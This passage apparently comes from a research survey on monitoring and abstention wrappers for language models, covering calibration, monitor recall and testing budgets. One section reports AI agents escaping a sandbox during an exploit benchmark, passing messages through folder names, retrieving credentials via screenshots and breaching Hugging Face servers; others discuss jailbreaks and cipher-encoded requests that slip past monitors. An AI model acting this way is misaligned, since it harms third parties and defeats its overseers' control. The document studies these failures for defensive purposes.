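Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they do. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 80% of a set of cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 50%. If the classifiers sent 90% of the tasks to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would solve 53%. So a score close to Opus 4.8's suggests that the classifiers caught most of the tasks. But benchmark writers don't usually disguise their tasks the way an attacker would.

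The comparison measures how much capability the wrapper removes, not how much harm it prevents. Mythos goes to vetted partners and Fable to the public, so a difference in misuse could come from the users rather than the wrapper.

Other properties belong to the model itself. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. The inference is reasonable for deception but less certain for cooperation with misuse, which the assessment also covered, because Fable's classifiers should prevent some of it.

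Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards. But the fallback depends on an older model staying in service. When Anthropic retires Opus 4.8, it will have to choose another fallback, and a more capable one would give attackers better answers even if the classifiers worked perfectly.

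False alarms do less harm when the system hands a flagged prompt to another model than when it refuses. If a pharmacy customer asks about a drug interaction and a classifier wrongly flags the question as dangerous chemistry, the customer still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. But the pharmacy's own wrapper then has to check answers from two models. A conformal threshold calibrated on a mixture of their answers keeps its guarantee for future answers only if the mixture stays the same. If Anthropic retuned its classifiers and the share of handovers rose from 2% to 10%, the threshold could become wrong even without a new model release. The service tells users when the weaker model is responding, so the pharmacy could at least track that share.

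### Astra at two levels of access

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which gives verified security workers more permissive access, allows a similar comparison. The table shows how many defensive cyber tasks each model completed with standard and Daybreak Blue access. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows a vulnerability can be used in an attack.

| Model and access | Proof-of-concept exploits | Cyber red-teaming |
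|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 5% | 8% |
| Astra, standard | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% |
| Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% |

Access level affected the completion of exploit tasks far more than the choice of model did. Moving from standard access to Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate by about 90 percentage points, while replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra changed the rate by less than 3 points at either level. OpenAI therefore kept what each access level allowed roughly the same despite a large increase in capability.

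Astra's standard safeguards combine trained refusals with monitors, so the classifiers account for only part of the 90-point difference, and the figures don't show how much. The low rates under these safeguards are also a drawback for defenders, who have legitimate reasons to do these tasks.

OpenAI has separately tested how well the models resist jailbreaks without production classifiers. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%. On severe biology requests, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%. The improvement is probably smaller for attacks in general, because OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to defeat its earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

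If a model refuses more by itself, its wrapper has less to catch. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of the cyber jailbreaks that get past the model. In 100 attempts, it would stop about 37 and miss roughly four for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 8 stopped and one missed for Astra. With the same recall, the monitor would stop about a fifth as many attacks for Astra. Each attack that succeeds may do more harm, however, because Astra is better at cyberattacks.

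The calculation also assumes that the monitor does equally well on attacks that fool either model. OpenAI says it trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared errors less likely.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. SecureBio tested each system as a whole from the outside, so the results can't show whether the model or the wrapper caused either difference.

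### Four warnings and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and were looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes in detail what its monitoring detected.

The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could use Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They turned it into a message board and later used flaws in it to get onto the internet, although OpenAI had four warnings.

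| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and also saw forbidden internet access | Cyber evaluations continued |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan for open ports on the research network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of Artifactory | Took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
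| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The breach took place from July 11 to 13, after the first three warnings. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both emphasise that OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI says some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The existing detectors would have been enough if the staff who investigated the June alert had stopped the evaluation, though more sensitive ones might have helped.

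The three automated alerts came from network activity, a service failure and account activity, not from a classifier reading the agents' text. Hugging Face also credited anomaly detection on its infrastructure, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI made the connection. These detectors are black-box in the strongest sense because they work without anyone knowing which model is acting, or whether the attacker is a model at all, so they need no refitting when a developer releases a new model. But Hugging Face's detector did not prevent the breach, and people still had to work out what the agents were doing after OpenAI's alerts.

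### Would the production monitors have stopped it?

OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, so the incident doesn't show that those classifiers fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21 and later brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that several of its safeguards would have caught the attack.

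OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible, but ExploitGym asks agents to write exploits. A classifier that blocks exploit-writing would probably block the assigned task as well as the break-in, so the evaluation couldn't run with it on.

A second safeguard, auto-review, has another model check any action that needs elevated permissions. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Unlike the first safeguard, it could in principle stop the escape while still allowing the task.

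OpenAI also found that its production instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. If that held in deployment, most of the protection would come from changing what the models try to do, and the monitors would have few attempts to catch.

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI revised and expanded this monitoring after the incident, so the claim is closer to a result on training data than to a held-out test. Even an early alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

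OpenAI has also changed its response procedure. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought they needed to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the teams it alerts can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

### From single actions to sequences

Many of the agents' actions looked harmless on their own. In one case, an agent put a small program inside a very long web address and asked a public screenshot service to open it. The program fetched data from other sites and displayed it on the page, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. Opening a page, taking a screenshot and reading an image are ordinary actions, but together they gave the agent a way to retrieve stolen credentials.

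The message board was just as hard to recognise from single actions. After OpenAI's repairs in early July, agents began to write messages in the names of folders. A monitor that checks one action at a time would detect an agent creating an oddly named folder, but following several agents over time could reveal that they were exchanging requests and answers.

OpenAI's expanded monitors therefore check sequences of activity as well as single actions. OpenAI has added a similar monitor to Astra for customers, but the interface affects how much the monitor can do. Some requests to the Responses API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check them individually but can't join them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. If the pharmacy's stock-ordering agent uses such requests, the pharmacy has to keep its own record of the whole run.

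The monitor also runs while the agent acts, instead of approving each action first. If the monitor takes 20 seconds to detect a problem and the agent places an order every five seconds, about four orders go through before the monitor can intervene. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur during this delay and that the monitor may miss some misbehaviour altogether.

False alarms also build up over long tasks, and OpenAI tells customers that the safeguards may interrupt long-running agents by mistake.

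### What a fall in flags can mean

OpenAI also uses monitoring to compare models. It re-ran 50,319 internal programming tasks with GPT-6 Sol and labelled the results for misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious cases, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had the same true rate of flags, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

But a model can receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because its misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI would have reported the same counts, 66 for the old model and 42 for the new one, if both had seriously misbehaved in 100 tasks and the labelling had missed more of the new model's cases. In a similar exercise, Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is less reliable to monitor than its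 predecessor's.

Production records have the same gap, because a company can count the attacks it blocked and the failures it later discovered, but not those that nobody noticed. Most of the figures also come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI hopes future models will behave so well that they never trigger the misalignment monitor, but a monitor that had stopped working would produce the same record.

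A company can tell the two apart only by creating known failures and counting how many the monitor catches. The pharmacy does this when it tests its monitor on 100 harmful replies after a model change. OpenAI says it is adding automated tests that regularly attack its research controls to check that they still work.

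## Comparisons across many models: which problems scale solved

A monitor may flag less because the newer model misbehaves less. Researchers study this by checking, across dozens of models without wrappers, whether the more capable ones also score better on safety. If they do, the problem may disappear in the next model without a wrapper.

### The capability-correlation study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exams and common-sense questions. They rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread, then used the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. This score captured 71% of the variation because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. It was −7.56 for a Qwen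 model with half a billion parameters and 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

They then computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which depends only on how the models rank on each. It is 100% if the models rank in the same order from best to worst on both, and −100% if the order is reversed. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

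The table gives the results most relevant to wrappers. For calibration and images, the study used plain accuracy instead of the capability score. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Safety measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, language models | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error, language models | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions | 20.1% |
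| Natural adversarial images (ImageNet-A) | ImageNet accuracy | 97.9% |
| Images altered by an attacker (PGD) | ImageNet accuracy | −41.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Capability score | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three kinds | Capability score | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | Capability score | −87.5% |

Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Better classifiers got more of them right, so a wrapper built to catch those mistakes would have had fewer and fewer to catch. In contrast, the more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. The study didn't cover anomaly detection, but in the comparisons of pretrained backbones, better networks helped much more with easy outliers than with hard ones.

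These figures describe a small sample of 26 models from 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Even if the models were independent of one another, the true correlation for RMS calibration error could be from about −20% to 55%, and the true jailbreak correlations could be close to zero. The Brier figure is much more precise, with a range of roughly 90% to 98%.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

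A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. RMS calibration error measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. If P(c) is the share of right answers among those with confidence c, the Brier score splits into two terms:

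Brier score = average of (P(c) − c)² + average of P(c) × (1 − P(c))

The first term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when P(c) is close to 0 or 1, as it is for any model that is nearly always right.

Suppose the pharmacy's old model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.7 × 0.3, so its Brier score is 0.21. The new model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 9 points, but its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The new model is much better by Brier score but worse by calibration error.

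Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is a poor way to compare calibration across models, although it can still compare calibration methods on the same model. But RMS calibration error doesn't show whether an abstention wrapper will work. The old model is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives every answer the same confidence, so no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A team can also largely correct calibration error by refitting the confidence scores on labelled answers, so the error may persist as models grow and still be easy to fix.

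### Repeats on later models

The general capability component has held up. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79% of the variation in benchmark scores across 421 models. It also warns that separate abilities would produce the same pattern if they improved together over time.

The negative correlation for jailbreaks has not held up. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025 with 50 forbidden requests in three jailbreak templates. The correlation between resistance and capability was 8% for 21 models and 34% for an expanded group of 41. The attacks and the capability measure differ from those of Ren and colleagues, so the models may not be the only reason for the change. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found large differences in jailbreak resistance between developers,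 which suggests that safety training affects resistance more than size does.

Their study also shows how easily such correlations mislead. Two agent-safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. Results also depended on the metric. On a test of whether models recognise unsafe agent runs, balanced accuracy had a 71% correlation with MMLU, but the share of harmless runs correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16%.

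*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) likewise found that a single ability explained only 47% of the variation in 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and needed three separate abilities to describe them. A correlation between capability and scores on one refusal benchmark therefore may not hold for another.

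### Do newer models abstain unaided?

The pharmacy could drop its abstention wrapper if newer models declined the questions they couldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no definite answer. In one example that would suit the pharmacy, a customer asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

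The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family barely changed this share. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate without making it abstain more, though results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

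An instruction describing when to abstain, which needs only black-box access, helped both kinds of model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to report it, which suggests that a white-box probe could help too.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses ranks higher, so developers who optimize for these benchmarks will produce models that guess. The same group published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models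 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* (2026).

Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and award t points for abstaining. At t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure earns 0.60 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than a percentage point.

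Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai's group abstained more often as the threshold t rose. But at t = 0.75, fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were right, and at t = 0.9, fewer than 90% were, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Moon also tried a wrapper that applied the threshold to a recalibrated P(True) score. The wrapper beat the instruction at t = 0.5 when it was calibrated on the same kind of questions, but did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75 when it was calibrated on one dataset and used on another.

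Other tests of recent models also found weak abstention. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models that control robots abstained on 9% to 39% of the test instructions, and GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Such expressions distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 56%, barely better than guessing.

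Some newer models do decline often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. But declining often doesn't make the remaining answers reliable. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of difficult factual knowledge, reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. The other columns below are calculated from those two figures.

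| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 because it declined to answer far more questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. A pharmacy that switched to it from GPT-5 would refer far more questions to the pharmacist, and the answers customers got from the model would be about as reliable as before.

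### From "uncorrelated with scale" to "worth studying"

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should leave problems that scaling will probably solve and work on those that will remain or get worse. The advice is sensible, but a correlation is weak evidence about which problems scaling will solve.

A low correlation may come from a noisy benchmark. Noise multiplies the true correlation by roughly the square root of the benchmark's reliability, the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation is 80% and the reliability is 0.2, the measured correlation will be about 36%, which Ren and colleagues would call low. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. It also doesn't show that the benchmark measures anything important.

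Changes in training may solve a problem that scale doesn't. Refusal training, for example, made GPT-6 Astra far more resistant to severe biology jailbreaks than its predecessor. If developers began to reward abstention in training, as Kalai and colleagues propose, models might get better at abstaining within a release or two.

A high correlation doesn't show that scale has nearly solved a problem. If 26 models scored between 50% and 51% on a benchmark in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but the best model would still fail almost half the time. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at how steeply scores rise with capability. Even a steep rise can leave harmful errors. If the pharmacy's error rate fell from 20% to 2%, 200 of its 10,000 daily answers would still be wrong, and the wrapper would have to withhold some answers to reach a target of 1%.

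An argument about what causes a problem is better evidence that the problem will last. Kalai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size. Someone or something will therefore have to decide when not to answer, though that could be the model itself rather than a wrapper.

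### What researchers with little compute can do

Correlations between capability and safety describe models without wrappers such as output monitors. Someone building a wrapper would learn more from the share of errors it stops on each model, and whether that share falls as models improve. A monitor that missed 5% of harmful replies from weak models and 30% from strong ones would be losing value even if harmful replies were becoming rarer.

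Researchers can measure this without running the models, because Desai and colleagues published the outputs and scores for all 53 models, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips to collect. A university group could run one fixed text monitor over the stored replies to a refusal benchmark, at most 1,000 per model, and plot the monitor's recall against model capability. The stored scores mark which replies the benchmark counts as harmful, though the group should check a sample by hand. The data contain only single exchanges, so testing a monitor for agents or an abstention score that compares several samples would require new runs.

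A group that builds a new test set can use the same data to check whether the test mostly measures capability. It should include several dozen models from different developers, because a comparison of only seven models suggested a trade-off that did not exist. It should also report the result for more than one metric. For abstention, it should include the error rate among the questions the model answered, because a model can look cautious just by declining more often.

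## How far results from small open models carry

Most papers test a wrapper on a few models, usually small ones. Testing it on dozens would show whether it stays useful. The newest commercial models in the sample below appear in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 agent systems on audits of patient records.

The table lists the guarded models in 16 papers from 2024 to 2026 on conformal prediction, abstention, and the detection of errors or toxic text. The papers are a convenience sample of those that name their guarded language models, so the counts describe only these papers. Rows are ordered roughly from the smallest models to the largest, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

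| Paper | Guarded models | Access the wrapper needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | 0.6B and 4B | White-box |
| Shihab and colleagues | 0.4B to 8B | Grey-box |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B in the main tests | Black-box or grey-box |
| Phillips and colleagues | 3B to 8B | White-box |
| Moon | 3B to 8B | Grey-box |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | 7B and 8B | White-box |
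| Su and colleagues | 7B and 13B | Black-box |
| Dong and Shinnou | 3B to 14B | Black-box or grey-box |
| McCabe and Huang | 3.8B to 32B | Black-box |
| Liu, Qiao and colleagues | Up to 32B | Black-box |
| Obeso and colleagues | Up to 70B | White-box |
| Deng and colleagues | 3B to 70B | White-box |
| Ou and colleagues | 1B to 4B, and DeepSeek-V3 | Black-box or grey-box |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Black-box |
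| Mouzouni | Mistral Small 24B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 models | Black-box |
| Chatrath and colleagues | 16 agent systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Black-box |

In ten of the 16 papers, the largest model had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and in six of those it had 8 billion or fewer. Limited access to closed models explains only part of this. Outside researchers can't run a white-box wrapper on a closed model, but nine of the papers tested wrappers that can work from text alone, and five of those nine still used only small open models. Su and colleagues had a good reason to do so, since they wanted to compare their method with others that need logits.

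### The same wrapper on small and large models

Ou and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running 16 confidence scores on four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and seven of those scores on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the AUROC of four of the seven on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which the models answered without written reasoning. SelfCheckGPT and Deg measure how well sampled answers agree, while Ecc measures how far they lie from their common centre.

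| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | 35% | 37% | 44% | 51% | 81% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 44% | 55% | 59% | 66% | 68% |
| Deg | 46% | 52% | 62% | 67% | 68% |
| Ecc | 54% | 47% | 36% | 33% | 39% |

BSDetector ranked last or next to last among the seven scores on every small model and first on DeepSeek-V3. A group that tested only the small models would have discarded the score that worked best on the large one. The small models solved very few of these problems, so their figures are uncertain by several points, but that uncertainty can't explain a gap of 30 points.

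This is probably because larger models judge their own answers better, and BSDetector relies partly on that judgment. Within each family, the larger model did about 10% better than the smaller one on stated confidence and P(True), and 7% better on BSDetector. But the Qwen models also beat the Llama models on all three methods, by 16%, 12% and 4%, so family can matter as much as size. BSDetector's advantage didn't extend to programming either. On HumanEval, its AUROC was 76% with Qwen3-4B and 45% with DeepSeek-V3.

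Rankings sometimes hold across models. Deng and colleagues tested six training-free scores on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the scores ranked in the same order on both models, with stated confidence last at about 53%. But these two models are close in size and from the same family, whereas DeepSeek-V3 differs from the small models in design and training as well as size.

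Mouzouni ran one conformal wrapper on models from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-4.1. For every model and benchmark, the prediction sets contained a correct answer on at least 93% of the questions that the model could solve at all. The experiment included no other wrapper, so it can't show whether a ranking of wrappers holds across models, but its results agree with the proof that coverage doesn't depend on the model's size.

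Results may not carry over from one frontier model to another either. In the audits that Chatrath and colleagues studied, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and an oversight policy decides which verdicts a clinician must review. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability with human review, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, or 96 fewer per 1,000 audits. Since the accuracies are almost equal, the difference probably comes from how well each model's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

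### Errors that are rarer and more consistent

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be of a different kind. Mouzouni shows why this matters for any wrapper that samples several answers. If each sample is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the chance that the most frequent of K answers is wrong is at most exp(−2K(p − ½)²). At p = 0.8, this upper bound falls from 17% with 10 samples to 0.5% with 30. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, more samples only make that answer look more certain.

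Suppose the pharmacy's old model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. On 200 of them its sampled answers disagree with one another, and on the other 100 it repeats the same mistake. An agreement score that catches every error of the first kind catches two thirds of all errors. If a new model gets only 60 questions wrong, with inconsistent answers on 10 and a repeated mistake on 50, the same score catches one sixth.

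Ou and colleagues found that the larger Qwen and Llama models had lower uncertainty scores than the smaller ones, and that Deg was much weaker on DeepSeek-V3's trivia answers than on those of the small models. But in Deng and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy held steady between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Longer answers and written reasoning

Many benchmark questions can be answered in a few words, but the pharmacy's customers expect a paragraph. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on reading questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that semantic entropy tended to sort longer answers into more clusters (rank correlation 0.83). It therefore probably loses even more information on a paragraph than on a single sentence.

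Written reasoning also changes which methods do best. Ou and colleagues report that it improved their ranking measures by 33% on GSM8K and 5% on TriviaQA, averaged over the small models and methods, but lowered them by 2% on HumanEval. Across the datasets, methods that compare several answers gained 16%, while those that use a single answer gained 10%. They tested DeepSeek-V3 only without written reasoning, so their comparison of small and large models doesn't cover the way many customers now use a strong model.

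### What an API hides

A method can do well on open models and be impossible to run on a commercial one. Ou and colleagues surveyed more than 60 methods and listed all 22 of the Bayesian and ensemble methods as white-box. In their experiments, answer probability ranked just behind the two best scores on the small models, but it is one of the nine scores with no result for DeepSeek-V3, which they treated as a black box.

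Researchers can imitate an API by ignoring an open model's logits, as Su and colleagues did. The imitation is incomplete because they still choose the temperature, see all the text the model generates, and know that the weights haven't changed between calibration and testing. A commercial API may remove any of these advantages. Scores computed from the model's written reasoning are especially vulnerable, since a provider may return only a summary of it.

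### Agents that work over many steps

Weak agents are poorly suited to testing a wrapper because they seldom finish long tasks, as in the customer-service study by Naagarajan and Streif. A stronger agent will get further and may fail at steps the weak one never reached.

The timing of the review also affects how many runs a test needs. If a person reviews only the finished result, Chatrath and colleagues can replay saved runs under any oversight policy, so testing twenty policies on 750 cases would take only the original 750 runs. If a reviewer can step in during a run, the intervention changes what the agent does next, so the team has to run or simulate every policy separately, which would take 15,000 runs for the same twenty policies.

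### More capable users and attackers

An attack can fail on a small model because the model doesn't understand it. Suppose someone uses a cipher to ask for a fatal dose and requests the answer in the same cipher. A small model may return nonsense, and the test would count this as a safe outcome even if the monitor had flagged nothing. A stronger model might decode the request and answer it in the cipher, a kind of text absent from the training data of a monitor trained on plain English.

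The attackers' skill matters as well. A fixed list of jailbreaks measures resistance to people who don't know about the wrapper. Anthropic's testers knew how its classifiers worked and could adapt their prompts. A university group can copy this on a small scale by giving a few students a description of the monitor and a week to defeat it. Their failure would still be weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

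### A small model as the judge

Researchers often use a language model to judge the guarded model's answers. If both models learned the same wrong dose limit for ibuprofen, the judge will mark the error as correct. McCabe and Huang reduced this risk by giving their judge a reference answer to compare with, so it didn't have to rely on what it had learned in training.

Mouzouni points out that a judge's systematic bias doesn't shrink with more samples or more verdicts, whereas conformal calibration on n human-checked examples has a coverage error of at most 1/(n + 1). Nineteen examples lower that limit to 5 percentage points.

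Even random marking errors distort the measured AUROC more as the guarded model improves. Suppose a judge overlooks 20% of wrong answers and wrongly fails 2% of right ones, regardless of the confidence score. If the model errs on 30% of questions, about 94% of the answers marked wrong are wrong, and a perfect confidence score would have a measured AUROC of 93%. If the model errs on 2%, more than half of the answers marked wrong are right, and the same perfect score would have a measured AUROC of only 72%. A researcher who saw the drop might conclude that the score had stopped working on the better model, when only the labels had become less reliable.

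### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose a wrapper makes no errors on n independent test cases. We can then claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below p if (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. When p is small, the minimum n is close to 3/p. The last column uses the pharmacist's three minutes per label.

| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error | Labelling time with no errors |
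|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 3 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 15 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 150 hours |

For a system that can abstain, these cases are the answers it gives. If the service answers 60% of questions, it needs about 500 questions to produce 299 answers, but the pharmacist only has to label those 299.

A wrapper that meets the claimed limit can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. A team should therefore plan to test more cases than the minimum and decide beforehand how many errors to allow.

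Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 quick human checks are enough to certify a model for a task. Fifty checks without an error would give a reliability level of 50/51, or 98%, and this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. But at 95% confidence, the same 50 checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%. That is enough to reveal a bad system but not to support a claim of 99% reliability.

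Comparing how many errors two wrappers catch takes even more data, because only the questions the model gets wrong are useful. A team needs roughly 200 errors to distinguish a wrapper that misses 10% of them from one that misses 20%, or fewer if both wrappers tend to miss the same ones. Collecting 200 errors takes about 670 questions if the model errs on 30% of them, but 10,000 questions, or 500 hours of labelling, if it errs on 2%. Frequent errors are therefore one reason small models are easier to study, and also one reason their results may not carry over to larger models.

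Harder questions produce errors faster and are a reasonable way to compare wrappers, but they can't establish the error rate of a service whose customers ask easier questions.

### The case for small models

A result on an open model can be checked years later because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the experiment. A commercial model may be gone within a year of its release. McCabe and Huang used five open models whose licences permit this kind of reuse. They estimate that their language-model experiments took 30 to 35 GPU-hours for nearly 30,000 combinations of model and question, plus about three days on an ordinary processor to sort the answers by meaning.

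Full access also lets researchers find out why a wrapper fails. Shihab and colleagues could fine-tune a model one task at a time and watch its score distribution move away from the old threshold. A customer who sees only that a commercial model's coverage has fallen can't run that experiment.

Some findings don't depend on model size. The conformal rank argument and the formula for the least possible abstention hold for any model. An activation probe also shouldn't transfer between unrelated models, however large they are. For these questions, researchers can use a small model to check, with little compute, that the theory and the code agree.

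If a paper claims that a method works on any language model, one properly run test in which it fails on a 1-billion-parameter model refutes the claim. Success on a small model does not show that the method works on frontier models, because that requires testing it on them.

Researchers sometimes conclude more than results from small open models support. Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift in two small Qwen models and concluded that the safety classifier should be retrained after every model update. They also write that their simulation probably understates the danger in practice, although in their appendix they say only that real updates may behave differently. Experiments that swapped the models provide stronger evidence for retraining.

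### A test protocol for a small budget

A university group can cover the main threats with five models and 1,500 questions.

1. Choose three sizes of open model from one family, one open model from another family, and one current commercial model. The three sizes can show a trend, and the other two show whether it extends beyond the family. Record the exact versions and dates.
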